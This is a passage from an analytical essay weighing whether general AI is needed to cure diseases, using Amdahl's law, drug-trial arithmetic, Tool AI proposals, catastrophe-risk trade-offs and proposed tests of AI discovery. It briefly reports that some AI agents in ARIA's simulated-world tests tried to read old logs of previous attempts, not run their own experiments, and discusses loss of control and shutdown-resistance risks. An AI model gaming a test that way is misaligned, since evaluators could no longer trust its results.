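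Neither reading settles premise 3, because falling productivity doesn't show what the researchers lacked. A physicist who needs a bigger accelerator and one who needs a better theory both add to the number of researchers without adding to the results.

### Speeding up part of a drug programme

The effect of a bottleneck is easier to see in a single project. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, gives the speed-up of a whole process when only part of it gets faster:

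S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

- S is how many times faster the whole process becomes.
- p is the fraction of the original time taken by the part that gets faster.
- s is how many times faster that part becomes.

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, four in research and six in trials on people. If AI makes the research ten times faster, p is 0.4 and s is 10, so S is 1/(0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.6. Even if the research took no time, the drug would still take six years to develop.

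Only part of the trials is spent waiting for results, however. Suppose two of the six years are spent on recruiting patients, paperwork and preparing applications, and AI can make that work ten times faster too. Doctors might also find an early sign in the blood that reliably shows whether a drug will work, and so halve the four years of observation.

| What gets faster | Research | Recruitment and paperwork | Observation | Total | Speed-up |
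|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 years | 2 years | 4 years | 10 years | 1 |
| Research, ten times | 0.4 | 2 | 4 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Recruitment and paperwork as well, ten times | 0.4 | 0.2 | 4 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Observation as well, twice | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 | 2.6 | 3.8 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much depends on the work in the last column. Javorsky says that most trials for cancer or Alzheimer's disease must follow patients for five or six years. She calls finding reliable early biological signs the most valuable technical problem in medicine. Transformer notes that AI could help establish which signs are reliable, but only by learning from trials that run at the present speed.

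Amodei's forecast is about the total amount of progress, not the time each drug takes. If AI ran thousands of programmes at once, the total could be enormous even if each programme were slow. But slow programmes might miss his deadline of five to ten years. If every programme took 6.4 years, no drug begun during that period would arrive within five years, and only those begun in the first 3.6 years would arrive within ten. He assumes instead that a really effective drug could go from start to finish in about a year.

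His precedent is the Covid vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months and, he thinks, arguably should have approved in two. Javorsky uses the same vaccines to show how unusual the situation was. Covid symptoms appear within days of infection, so researchers can quickly tell from a trial whether a vaccine works, and scientists had been developing the underlying technology for more than a decade. Her argument is stronger than his for slow diseases. But if a cancer kills most patients within a year, a drug that saved nearly all of them would soon produce an obvious difference.

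### Three times as many drugs without faster trials

AI could do a lot of good without shortening trials at all. The number of drugs that reach patients is

approved drugs = drugs entering trials × probability of success.

If 100 drugs enter trials and 10% succeed, patients get 10 new drugs. If better judgement raises the success rate to 30%, they get 30. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, rightly points out in Transformer that better odds of a drug working don't speed up the process of proving that it works. But tripling the number of working drugs would still be a very large gain for patients.

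A higher success rate also eases two of the shortages Javorsky describes. She told the Center for Humane Technology that AI can produce any number of new molecules but can't produce more patients to test them on. If each drug's trials need 1,000 patients, then at a success rate of 10%, it takes 10,000 patients to get one drug approved, most of them in trials of drugs that fail. At 30%, it takes about 3,300.

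Money works in much the same way. If a drug's trials cost $100 million and an approved drug would earn $500 million, a 10% chance of success is worth $50 million, so the company gives up. A 30% chance is worth $150 million, so the trials go ahead. Better judgement would therefore rescue some drugs that now seem to fail because of bad incentives. It would do little for an antibiotic that doctors hold in reserve, because that drug would earn very little even if it were approved.

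Choosing the right patients could help even with drugs that already exist. Suppose a drug gives an extra ten months of life to 30% of patients and does nothing for the rest, so that the average gain is three months. The number of patients needed to detect an effect is roughly proportional to

1 / (size of the effect)².

If a trial enrolled only the patients who respond to the drug, the effect would be 3.3 times as large and the trial would need about an eleventh as many people. Doctors would have to test about three patients to find each suitable one, but they would still test 70% fewer people than the original trial enrolled. *AI After Drug Development*, published in Asterisk, is by someone who works on models of the tissue around tumours to predict which patients will respond to a drug.

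Amodei blames bureaucracy for some of the slowness of drug trials, but thinks much of the delay comes from testing drugs that barely work, which takes large numbers of patients. The average cancer drug adds only a few months of life and has serious side effects. He thinks the best way to speed up trials is to find much better drugs.

A rise from 10% to 30% is still hypothetical. Transformer reported in 2026 that no drug discovered by AI had yet reached the market. If the rise happens, it may come from the specialised systems Javorsky already supports, which predict toxicity or match drugs to patients. The arithmetic is therefore a good argument that intelligence is scarce in drug development, but it doesn't show that the intelligence has to be general.

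### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists call what one more unit of something adds its "marginal returns". For example, more pilots won't help an air force that has run out of planes. Amodei suggests asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. The things he thinks might limit the benefit include the speed of cells and animals, missing data, systems too complex to predict, and human rules and habits. Much of this list overlaps with Javorsky's argument.

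They disagree about whether intelligence can remove the limits. Amodei's "virtual biologist" would direct people or robots in the laboratory and invent new ways to measure things. If nobody had collected the right data, it would work out how to collect them. On this view, data are often missing because of a shortage of intelligence.

His evidence is that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of the progress in biology. Most are tools, such as gene sequencing, new microscopes and CRISPR. The same people often make several of them, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck or money. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, he writes, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

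This is a good argument, but not as strong as it looks. Scientists who have made one famous discovery can raise money more easily for the next, so repeated success isn't purely a sign of skill. Biologists first saw the CRISPR sequences in the 1980s but didn't show until 2007 that bacteria use them as an immune defence. They spent much of the 25 years finding out what the sequences were, which took experiments as well as insight.

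The overall speedup also depends on how the great discoveries combine with the rest of the work. Suppose they supply half of all progress and AI makes them come ten times as fast. If the other half continues separately at its old pace, total progress rises to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5, or 5.5 times its old rate. If every advance needs both kinds of work, one after the other, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of only 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. To get his factor of ten, Amodei has to assume nearly everything else follows from the great discoveries without much delay.

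Benjamin Jones tried to quantify Amodei's phrase. His model divides research tasks into those done by people and those done by machines, which include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as computers. He assumes that slow tasks limit overall progress, as in Amdahl's law, and this assumption fits an earlier estimate for a typical scientific field. About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. If all the machines this pays for became infinitely productive, removing a third of the work would make progress 1.5 times as fast. Spending the money saved on the remaining tasks would speed up progress by another factor of 1.5, making it 2.25 times as fast in total.

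Progress speeds up much more if AI also takes over tasks that people do now. The upper limits in Jones's model are:

| Share of people's research tasks that machines take over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

These limits assume infinitely productive machines of every kind, so real gains would be smaller. But they still show why a machine that does half of a scientist's job brilliantly may be worth much less than one that does nearly all of it fairly well. This is one of the better arguments for wanting a general system, and it supports Amodei's idea of a virtual biologist over a brilliant analyst. It also explains why the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a poor guide to progress in medicine. Mathematics is nearly all thinking, while Jones expects that fields with a large share of experiments, such as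 drug development, may speed up only modestly even with superintelligence.

That depends on how much physical work AI can take over. Semafor published an optimistic forecast in which humanoid robots handle mice and slice tissue in laboratories that run day and night, while AI chooses the next experiment. AI agents can already run thousands of experiments on computer models of cells, but experiments on real mice are harder. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that robots still struggle with laboratory work, which requires constant small decisions, and that nobody can reproduce the human hand. Transformer expects suitable robots to take years, if not decades. Even a laboratory with a million such robots couldn't find out in a month whether a drug lengthens a monkey's life.

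Manufacturing is more promising. CAR-T therapy, which reprograms a patient's own immune cells to attack a cancer, costs more than $400,000, largely because each dose is made for one person. Javorsky hopes AI will make it cheaper and easier to produce near the patient. She also cites estimates that administration wastes 30% to 40% of American health spending, much of it on work that AI could do. In administration, a system no more intelligent than an experienced clerk could bring treatment to many people.

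Marcus, a longstanding critic of exaggerated claims about AI, agrees with Javorsky about incentives but thinks she underrates the need for better algorithms. Many drugs fail because biologists don't understand the body well enough, and he thinks beating cancer will take AI that reasons much better about chemistry and biology. His position is more plausible than the claim that a lack of intelligence is the whole problem, or hardly any of it, because drug developers waste years on compounds that a more intelligent person would have rejected, but patients also wait years for results that greater intelligence couldn't speed up.

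Some of the remaining delay is up to governments. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) calls for regulators to prepare for a flood of new treatments and to avoid excessive scepticism about those that work unexpectedly well. Javorsky wants the FDA to give drugs conditional approval sooner and withdraw them quickly if larger trials go badly. An AI could draft either reform in an afternoon, but legislators and officials would still have to agree to it and decide how much risk patients should take.

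## Could narrower systems bring the benefits at less risk?

Patients who join a drug trial accept its risks for themselves, but a company that builds general AI to discover drugs exposes everyone to the risks, including people who would rather wait longer for a cure. The two-step plan therefore also needs premises 5 and 6, that people can direct a general system safely and that the gain is worth the cost and the risk. Someone who agrees that general AI would cure cancer soonest could still reject either premise and build something safer.

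### Tool AI

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, where Javorsky also works, proposes what to build instead. He thinks the worst dangers come from combining autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (working across many subjects), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He uses "AGI" for a system that has all three at or above the level of the most capable people. Hassabis's definition covers all the abilities of the mind but doesn't include how independently the system acts.

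Aguirre wants governments to prevent systems with all three properties for now and to encourage Tool AI, which lacks at least one of them. A Tool AI doesn't have to be specialised, so scientists would have much more than a collection of systems like AlphaFold. Aguirre would allow a very clever system that answered questions on any subject, as long as it was passive. He would also let people connect many limited systems into a powerful one, provided they could monitor how the parts worked together.

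*What if we just didn't build AGI*, a forum post that supports the scheme, classes AlphaFold as intelligent only, and language models such as GPT-4 as intelligent and general. The same reasoning can be extended to other scientific systems:

| System | Autonomous | General | Highly capable | Under Aguirre's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold and weather models | No | No | Yes | Allowed |
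| Adam, the robot that tested ideas about yeast genes | Yes | No | No | Allowed |
| A language model that only answers scientists' questions | No | Yes | Yes | Allowed, with care |
| Teams of agents that plan and run experiments | Partly | Yes | Increasingly | Close to the limit |
| Amodei's "virtual biologist" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not until it is provably safe |

Most of the science that AI has helped with so far would still be possible with narrower systems. Aguirre writes that nuclear physics doesn't need an AI nuclear physicist, because people already do that job, and that medicine would speed up if biologists and chemists had powerful tools. He would like the United States to fund a national programme of AI for science. Such a programme could also pay for the measurements and datasets that Javorsky wants.

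The teams of agents complicate Aguirre's argument. When he published his essay in March 2025, language models mostly acted only when instructed. By 2026, agents were running thousands of virtual cell experiments in a month, with one person steering them only occasionally. Aguirre admits in a footnote that pushing hard on one of the three properties tends to raise the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that can't easily be made autonomous. A limit that depends on keeping models passive is hard to defend if anyone with access to a model can write software that turns it into an agent.

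He therefore adds a limit that is easier to check. Governments would cap the computation used to train a model at 10²⁷ operations, more than anyone had used at the time, and cap the speed at which it runs at 10²⁰ operations a second. Training AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as training GPT-4, so the training cap wouldn't affect it. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would also be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for any harm whether or not they were careless. They could avoid this liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably under control.

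Narrow systems can still be dangerous. Aguirre thinks an AI with expertise in virology should face tougher rules than other systems, even if it is narrow and passive, because it could help someone design a dangerous virus. The scheme is a reasonable guide to the risk of losing control of an AI, but a poor guide to the risk of people misusing one.

For systems that act on their own, Aguirre wants a numerical guarantee, such as a probability of failure, with a reason to believe it. He hopes that AI will eventually help to prove mathematically that a system has certain properties, such as letting a person shut it down. But nobody has defined precisely what it would mean for an enormous neural network to remain under control, and a computer can't check a proof of something undefined. An AI good enough to write such proofs might also have to be a very capable general-purpose model, in which case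 it would itself be close to Aguirre's limit.

Aguirre concedes that curing all diseases will take longer without general AI, and calls this "a real cost." But he argues that building it too early would be a worse mistake than waiting too long, because people who wait can still build it later and almost everyone will still benefit, whereas people who build it too early may not get a second chance. The weak point in this argument is that people who die during the wait don't benefit at all.

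Karl von Wendt's *We don't need AGI for an amazing future* (2023) makes a similar case for specialised systems. He argues that AlphaFold doesn't need a model of the world that includes itself, so it will never try to gain power or avoid being switched off. People give such systems a problem and decide what to do with the answer, so controlling them mostly means controlling the people who use them, which is hard but familiar. He expects specialised AI to provide cures for most diseases. He concedes that many narrow systems would be no match for one superintelligence, that they might cost more to develop, and that in combination they might start to behave like a general AI.

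One reader supported him with a comparison from biology. Stem cells can become almost any kind of cell, but they are especially likely to turn cancerous. The body keeps only about 200,000 of them among more than 30 trillion cells, and specialised cells perform nearly all its functions. The comparison can also support DeepMind's plan, because every specialised cell descends from a more general one, much as Hassabis expects a general AI to build specialised systems.

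### Are usefulness and danger the same thing?

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, takes the opposite view. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good, a reader, Guy Raveh, suggested to him that developers could speed up tools like AlphaFold while slowing down language models. Barnett replied in March 2026 that AlphaFold would matter much less for health than "general-purpose digital agents that can substitute for human workers" in many jobs. He has an interest in the answer because he is a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work.

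Barnett's example is the MRI scanner. More spending on medical research in 1925 wouldn't have given hospitals MRI scanners, because the scanners depended on other industries, such as large-scale helium liquefaction, that medical research would never have created. Similarly, he doubts that better medical AI alone could cure cancer or prevent Alzheimer's disease, because someone also has to manufacture the drugs, run the trials, build the clinics and do much other work. Critics cite these bottlenecks as evidence that intelligence won't cure cancer, but Barnett sees them as a reason to build AI that can work on all of them.

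Benjamin Jones's model of research partly supports the case for general AI. In the model, progress speeds up far more when machines take over nearly all of people's research tasks than when they take over half. Tool AI is designed to leave some tasks to people, and those tasks may limit how fast research advances.

Barnett then argues that nobody can have the benefits without the danger, because general agents would speed up technology for the same reason that people worry about them, which is that they could do so much. "Their utility is precisely what makes them risky," he writes. If he is right, Tool AI is safer only because it is less useful.

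Usefulness and danger are linked, but more loosely than Barnett suggests. A narrow virology system could be very dangerous while doing little for most patients, and AlphaFold has been very useful while posing little danger of escaping anyone's control. Much also depends on how much of an agent's usefulness comes from acting without permission. If an agent writes a program in an hour and a person then spends an hour checking it, supervision doubles the time. But if a scientist spends a month checking an AI's plan for a four-year drug trial, supervision adds only about 2%. Human control therefore causes little delay where slow experiments set the pace, as they often do in medicine. It causes much more in software, where developers have the strongest commercial reasons to remove it. The delay also grows if the AI has thousands of plans and there are only a few scientists to check them.

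Charlie Guthmann, another reader, thought Barnett was too confident about the medical benefits of general AI. Drugs take many years to reach patients, and a lack of hypotheses is mostly not the reason. Even if a sufficiently good general AI arrived in 2030 and could invent drugs immediately, Guthmann would expect the first significant effects in the early 2040s. He also found it inconsistent that Barnett sets aside AI's effects on the distant future because nobody can predict them, but treats the benefits over the next few decades as almost certain.

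### Counting the lives lost to delay

The journalist Kelsey Piper made the case against delay in a 2023 essay on the costs of caution. About 150,000 people die every day, and sufficiently advanced medicine could in some sense prevent nearly all of those deaths. The world has only tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers, and AI could provide hundreds of millions of better ones. A cure for cancer that someone expected in 2200 might therefore come within years of such an AI. Piper's grandparents were in their nineties, and she thought advanced AI might be their best chance of living much longer. She still wanted to go more slowly, because a catastrophe might be impossible to recover from.

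Some of her readers questioned the count. One pointed out that caution about language models needn't delay other kinds of medical AI. Another doubted that more researchers would help as much as she thought, since developing a Covid vaccine took far less time than testing and distributing it. A third, who had thought about the question while their wife was dying, accepted that people like her might die because of caution but still thought the risks were too great.

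Others asked who would get the cures. Demsas (2026), in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*, cites figures showing that modern drugs cure about 95% of the hepatitis C patients who take them, but that two thirds of patients don't get proper treatment. General AI might make treatment cheaper, but that wouldn't guarantee that anyone would pay for it.

Piper's view of the benefits seems to have become more cautious too. Demsas was surprised to find her sceptical in 2026 about AI's prospects in cancer research. Piper's reason was that language models are good at tasks whose results can be verified, and curing cancer involves many tasks whose results can't be. If cures would come more slowly than she thought in 2023, delaying general AI would cause fewer deaths than her earlier view implied.

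Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out the cost of delay more formally. He is a philosopher who became well known for warning that superintelligence could end humanity. Here he considers only the interests of people who are already alive, and compares building superintelligence with risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. If a successful superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, people would live about 1,400 more years on average, rather than 40. Building it lengthens the average life if

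(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

- x is the chance that it kills everyone at once.

The condition holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the 1,400 years would become 60 and the limit would fall to 33%. The 97% figure therefore depends on a cure for ageing, which is a much bigger promise than a cure for cancer.

Bostrom's argument also depends on comparing superintelligence now with no superintelligence ever. He then asks how long people should wait while safety research lowers the risk. In his model, the best wait is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and research lowers it slowly. But he assumes that one person in 40 dies each year before superintelligence arrives. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day works out at 62 million a year, or about one person in 130. His model therefore overstates deaths during a short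 wait by a factor of about three, though the real death rate would rise during a long wait as people aged.

Bostrom also thinks the best time to build superintelligence could be considerably later if specialised AI, or medicine without AI, produced a breakthrough against ageing. Suppose people expected the death rate from ageing to fall by 90% within five years. About as many people would then die during a 50-year wait as would die in 9.5 years at today's rate (5 + 45 × 0.1). People who fear general AI therefore have a good reason to invest in specialised medical AI, since each success would reduce the number of deaths during the wait. Bostrom doubts that anything short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, partly because new treatments have to go through clinical trials. Yet in his model the death rate falls as soon as a superintelligence succeeds, with no delay for trials.

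Bostrom and Aguirre also disagree about when to wait. Bostrom often prefers to reach general AI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely, because safety researchers would learn most from the real system. Aguirre thinks it is dangerous to build a system first and decide afterwards whether it is safe, because the developer will be under enormous pressure to use it and someone may steal it. Bostrom is probably right that researchers would learn most from the real system, but his plan would require a company to hold back its most valuable product while its rivals catch up.

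In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, although many people alive today care about them. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He thinks developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, which Bostrom doesn't discuss. Bostrom replied to a similar criticism in a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said he wouldn't endorse this narrow point of view all things considered, but that it might be one part of a better one.

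Javorsky disputes the argument that if superintelligence can cure cancer, anyone who wants to slow it down is "essentially letting people die", as the Center for Humane Technology puts it. If the cure would work, this fairly describes a real harm of delay. But it is just as fair to say that anyone who hurries is risking the lives of people who never agreed to it, so neither description shows whether delay or haste would do more harm.

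### A break-even example

Suppose companies can either build general AI as soon as possible, or build only Tool AI until general AI is safer. The second route delays general AI by *d* years. The two routes cost the same number of lives when

p = (d × b) / L

- p is the added chance of disaster on the general route, compared with the slower one.
- b is the number of deaths a year that general AI would prevent and Tool AI would not.
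- L is the number of lives lost in the disaster.

The inputs in this example are invented, except for the world's roughly 8 billion people and 60 million deaths a year. Suppose that relying on Tool AI first would delay general AI by ten years, the length Hassabis mentioned when he described his CERN for AI, and that general AI would prevent 20 million deaths a year that Tool AI wouldn't. Building general AI without the delay would then save 200 million more lives. A disaster that killed everyone would kill 40 times that many, so the expected gains and losses are equal if building general AI without the delay adds 1/40, or 2.5 percentage points, to the chance of such a disaster. If it adds more than that, it is better to wait.

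| What changes | d | b | L | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 years | 20 million | 8 billion | 2.5 points |
| Shorter delay | 2 years | 20 million | 8 billion | 0.5 |
| Longer delay | 30 years | 20 million | 8 billion | 7.5 |
| Tool AI prevents most of the same deaths | 10 years | 4 million | 8 billion | 0.5 |
| General AI ends all deaths and Tool AI prevents none | 10 years | 60 million | 8 billion | 7.5 |
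| The disaster also costs 72 billion future lives | 10 years | 20 million | 80 billion | 0.25 |

Counting lives instead of years of life makes the general route look better than it should if it cures diseases but not ageing. If each prevented death gave a patient ten more years, while the disaster took 40 years from the average person, the first figure would fall from 2.5 points to about 0.6. If general AI also cured ageing, the disaster would also deprive everyone of the extra centuries they could have lived, and the figure would return to about 2.5.

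Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. The formula gives the same answers if general AI would end all deaths and Tool AI would prevent none. But it favours the ten-year delay if *b* is below 8 million, because the delay would then lead to fewer than 80 million extra deaths, or 1% of the world's population. Whether a long delay is worth it can therefore depend on how useful specialised medical AI is.

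Still, the most important input is the added chance of disaster. In the rows that count only people alive today, the break-even point stays between 0.5 and 7.5 percentage points, but estimates of how much a delay would reduce the risk vary much more. Barnett thinks a delay would hardly reduce it, because technologies such as planes and anaesthesia became safer through use rather than through pauses. *What if we just didn't build AGI* reports that Amodei said in 2023 that the chance of AI going catastrophically wrong for civilisation might be between 10% and 25%. If waiting cut that chance by eight percentage points, waiting would be the better choice in every row of the table.

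How much a delay reduces the risk of catastrophe depends on what people do with the time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares how much another month of safety research would protect later development with the danger a laboratory faces during that month. In one of its examples, a one-year pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. If the research were less productive, the same pause could achieve little or even raise the risk.

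Bostrom warns that a badly enforced pause could also push the work towards less careful developers or into secret military programmes. The general route would then be safer, and *p* would be negative. Supporters of Tool AI therefore need governments to enforce the limits almost everywhere. *What if we just didn't build AGI* admits that checking compliance with such a ban would probably be far harder than monitoring missile silos.

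## What would show the argument to be wrong?

How much risk is worth taking for general AI depends on how much good it would do, which both sides have mostly had to guess so far. Future events could settle part of the disagreement if people agree beforehand on what would count against the argument. Different events would count against the necessity, sufficiency and speed claims. If biologists with a specialised system cured Alzheimer's disease next year, the necessity claim would be false for that disease, but a general AI might still have been able to cure it.

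### What each claim rules out

The necessity claim is hard to refute because it covers only "some" major problems. AlphaFold showed that it is false for protein structures, but a defender can always reply that they had other problems in mind. To make the claim testable, they have to name a problem in advance. A virtual cell is an obvious choice because the problem is messy and specialised systems are still far from solving it. If researchers build a reliable virtual cell before general AI exists, the claim is false for cells. If nobody has built one by 2040, the result is harder to interpret, because the problem might require general AI or just another 20 years of measurements.

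Solving a problem is also more impressive if people named it in advance. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about dangerous AI for decades. He says that after earlier results people could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. The Riemann hypothesis was different because people had named it beforehand as a warning sign more often than any other problem. Häggström (2026) reports in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that six weeks earlier OpenAI had announced 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem. Even a list that long doesn't show what share of such problems the system can solve.

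The sufficiency claim would be false if general AI existed and the great problems remained unsolved. The test needs a time limit, because otherwise a defender can always ask for one more year. A fair limit might be one year for a mathematical proof and ten years for a drug, since the trials alone can take six. The system would also need a laboratory and a budget, because failure without them would be weak evidence against the claim. Suppose it designs a good cancer drug but can't find enough patients to test it on. That would still count as a failure, even if its defenders said it had done its part, because the claim is that general AI is enough to solve everything else, including cancer.

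To test the speed claim, researchers would have to compare a field that uses general systems with a similar field that doesn't. A simple measure is

relative speed-up = (A after / A before) / (B after / B before)

- A is the rate of progress in the field that gets general systems, before and after it gets them.
- B is the rate in the comparison field over the same periods.

Suppose field A goes from 10 solved problems a year to 30, while field B, using specialised systems, goes from 10 to 20. Field A's rate triples and field B's doubles, so the relative speed-up is 3 divided by 2, or 1.5. The speed claim fails for these fields if that ratio is 1 or less.

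It is hard to find two similar fields to compare. Mathematics advanced enormously in the autumn of 2026, but comparing it with cell biology would mostly measure how much easier it is to check a proof than a cell model. Scientists may also adopt general systems first in fields that were about to advance anyway. A funder could avoid both problems by choosing 40 similar laboratories and randomly assigning half to receive general AI agents and half to receive the same amount of money for specialised software and experiments. The funder would have to start soon, because it is already difficult to find scientists who don't use a chatbot.

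### Ways to avoid being wrong

Even with such tests, a defender could rescue the argument by changing the definition of general AI. According to heise's *Google DeepMind CEO*, the standard Hassabis set in Davos was a new Einstein, or in art a Picasso or a Mozart. Hardly any human meets it. If a very capable system spent ten years failing to cure cancer, a defender could say that it had never been general AI and keep the sufficiency claim.

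If a less capable system cured cancer, a defender of the necessity claim could also loosen the definition of general AI to include it. Hassabis used looser definitions in 2015 and 2024, but there is no clear case of him changing his definition to explain away a result.

Hybrid systems also let both sides avoid being proved wrong, because it isn't always clear whether to call these systems general or specialised. In the 2026 virtual cell contest, one team's language model agents wrote and tested a specialised model of cells. If that team had won, a defender of the argument could have credited the general agents and a critic the specialised model. After a poor result, the defender could have blamed the specialised model and the critic the agents.

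By Hassabis's definition, nobody has built general AI yet, so anything that people and machines achieve before somebody does counts against the necessity claim, even if a general-purpose language model did most of the work. Researchers can test the speed claim by removing the general part of a hybrid and measuring how much worse the hybrid performs without it.

A defender can also keep postponing the date, so that the prediction can never be shown to be wrong. So far Hassabis's forecasts for general AI have moved closer, while Isomorphic's first clinical trial has slipped by a year, which is an ordinary delay in drug development.

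Critics can also protect their view from any evidence against it. Someone who decides after each success that the problem wasn't real science, or that the people involved did the important part, will never have to admit that AI has made a discovery.

### General relativity from old books

Hassabis has proposed his own tests for general AI. In one, a system with only pre-1910 knowledge has to find general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time. Accounts of this test differ. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) gives the cutoff as 1911, while *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese commentary, gives it as 1901 and the target as special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory of space and time.

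The cutoff year affects how hard the test is. In 1907 Einstein had the idea that acceleration mimics gravity, and he soon published it in a review article. A system with a cutoff of 1910 could have read that article, so it would start with one of the main ideas of general relativity. A system with a cutoff of 1901 would have neither this idea nor special relativity.

To run the test, researchers have to train a new model on old text, and several groups have begun to do so. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a modern model to behave as if its knowledge ended earlier doesn't reliably remove the later knowledge.

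Michael Hla, an independent researcher, made the most direct attempt by training a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily based on reporting in Nature, describes how Hla told the model about physical effects already observable at the time and gave it the thought experiment about a lift that had helped Einstein towards general relativity. When he asked about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But the model couldn't develop the suggestion, and it failed most of the time, usually by imitating the language of old physics without understanding it.

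Levine and colleagues trained a larger model, talkie, on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from before 1931. That text includes general relativity, so talkie can only be tested on later discoveries, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines. But its output includes facts from after the cutoff, such as who was president of the United States in 1936, the existence of the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text can slip in because old books often have modern introductions or wrong dates in library catalogues. A single stray paragraph about curved space could let a model pass Hassabis's test from memory.

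For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) filtered their text more strictly and ended up with 54 billion tokens. Only 0.13% of those tokens came from papers from the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences. Their model scored 27.9% on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, compared with about 25% for guessing and 51.6% for a small modern model. A model that can barely answer school science questions won't discover general relativity, so its failure to do so is very weak evidence about what a more capable system could do.

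Talkie and the 1913 model also learned almost entirely from English, although Einstein published in German and much of the geometry he needed was in German, French or Italian. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That would be a great improvement but still far below the models of 2026. Unless developers find ways to learn much more from less text, the test may remain unfair to the machine.

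Using an invented world avoids the shortage of old text. ARIA (2026), a British government agency that funds research, tests AI agents in simulated worlds whose rules they have to discover by experiment. No book contains the rules, so a model can't have learned them in training. But early versions of the test left old logs where the agents could find them, and some agents tried to read about previous attempts instead of doing their own experiments.

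Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues ran a similar experiment in July 2026, according to Science and Technology Daily. They gave an AI model data from several simulated solar systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits, but it produced a different, incorrect law for each system. A person who noticed that the laws disagreed would probably look for one that covered every system.

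### Can a language model make the leap?

Some researchers think that language models will fail the 1910 test however much text they have. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that the evidence in Einstein's time gave a machine almost nothing to learn from. Newton's theory made predictions with only tiny errors, and astronomers blamed the one known anomaly, in Mercury's orbit, on an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had hardly any to reduce.

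Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, separates Einstein's choice of physical principles, such as the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, from his search for equations that satisfied them. In 1913 Einstein and his friend Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations but rejected them because of a mistaken assumption, and Einstein took two more years to recover. Zahavy thinks a modern language model, given the principles, could plausibly derive general relativity and avoid such mistakes, but he doesn't think it could invent the principles.

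The distinction is useful because it allows partial success. Testers could supply all the principles, then some, then none, and record how much help a system needs. But Zahavy goes too far when he calls language models "structurally incapable" of the leap, since one discovery in 1915 can't show that no future model will be able to make it. He also accepts that an AI might notice that Maxwell's constant speed of light conflicts with Newton's absolute time. Such a conflict gives a machine something to work on even when its predictions are accurate.

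### Asking a question as deep as Riemann's

Hassabis's other test is whether a system can come up with a "beautiful or meaningful conjecture" like the Riemann hypothesis. He considers this much harder than solving a difficult problem. Programs have produced conjectures before. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, mention Graffiti, which generated conjectures about networks, and the Ramanujan Machine, which did so in number theory. They say the ability to ask the right questions is missing. Their table of discoveries in physics gives examples of AI finding new solutions and new laws, but has only a question mark for new mathematical frameworks.

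It can take a very long time to see how deep a question is. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Riemann, who wrote in 1859 that he had put aside the search for a proof after a few attempts because it seemed "dispensable for the immediate objective" of his work. A panel of judges in 1859 might not have rated the question highly either, since Riemann himself didn't treat it as urgent. An AI could pose an equally deep question in 2027 and get no credit for it until the 2060s.

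A quicker test would be to send mathematicians a mix of conjectures by AI systems and by leading researchers, without names attached, and ask which ones they would most like to work on. Ten years later, the testers could check which conjectures had led to important new work. Hassabis wants several examples of real invention, perhaps including a game as elegant as Go, followed by an exhaustive search for weaknesses in the system. This is sensible, but he would need to specify how many examples are required before a system could fail the test.

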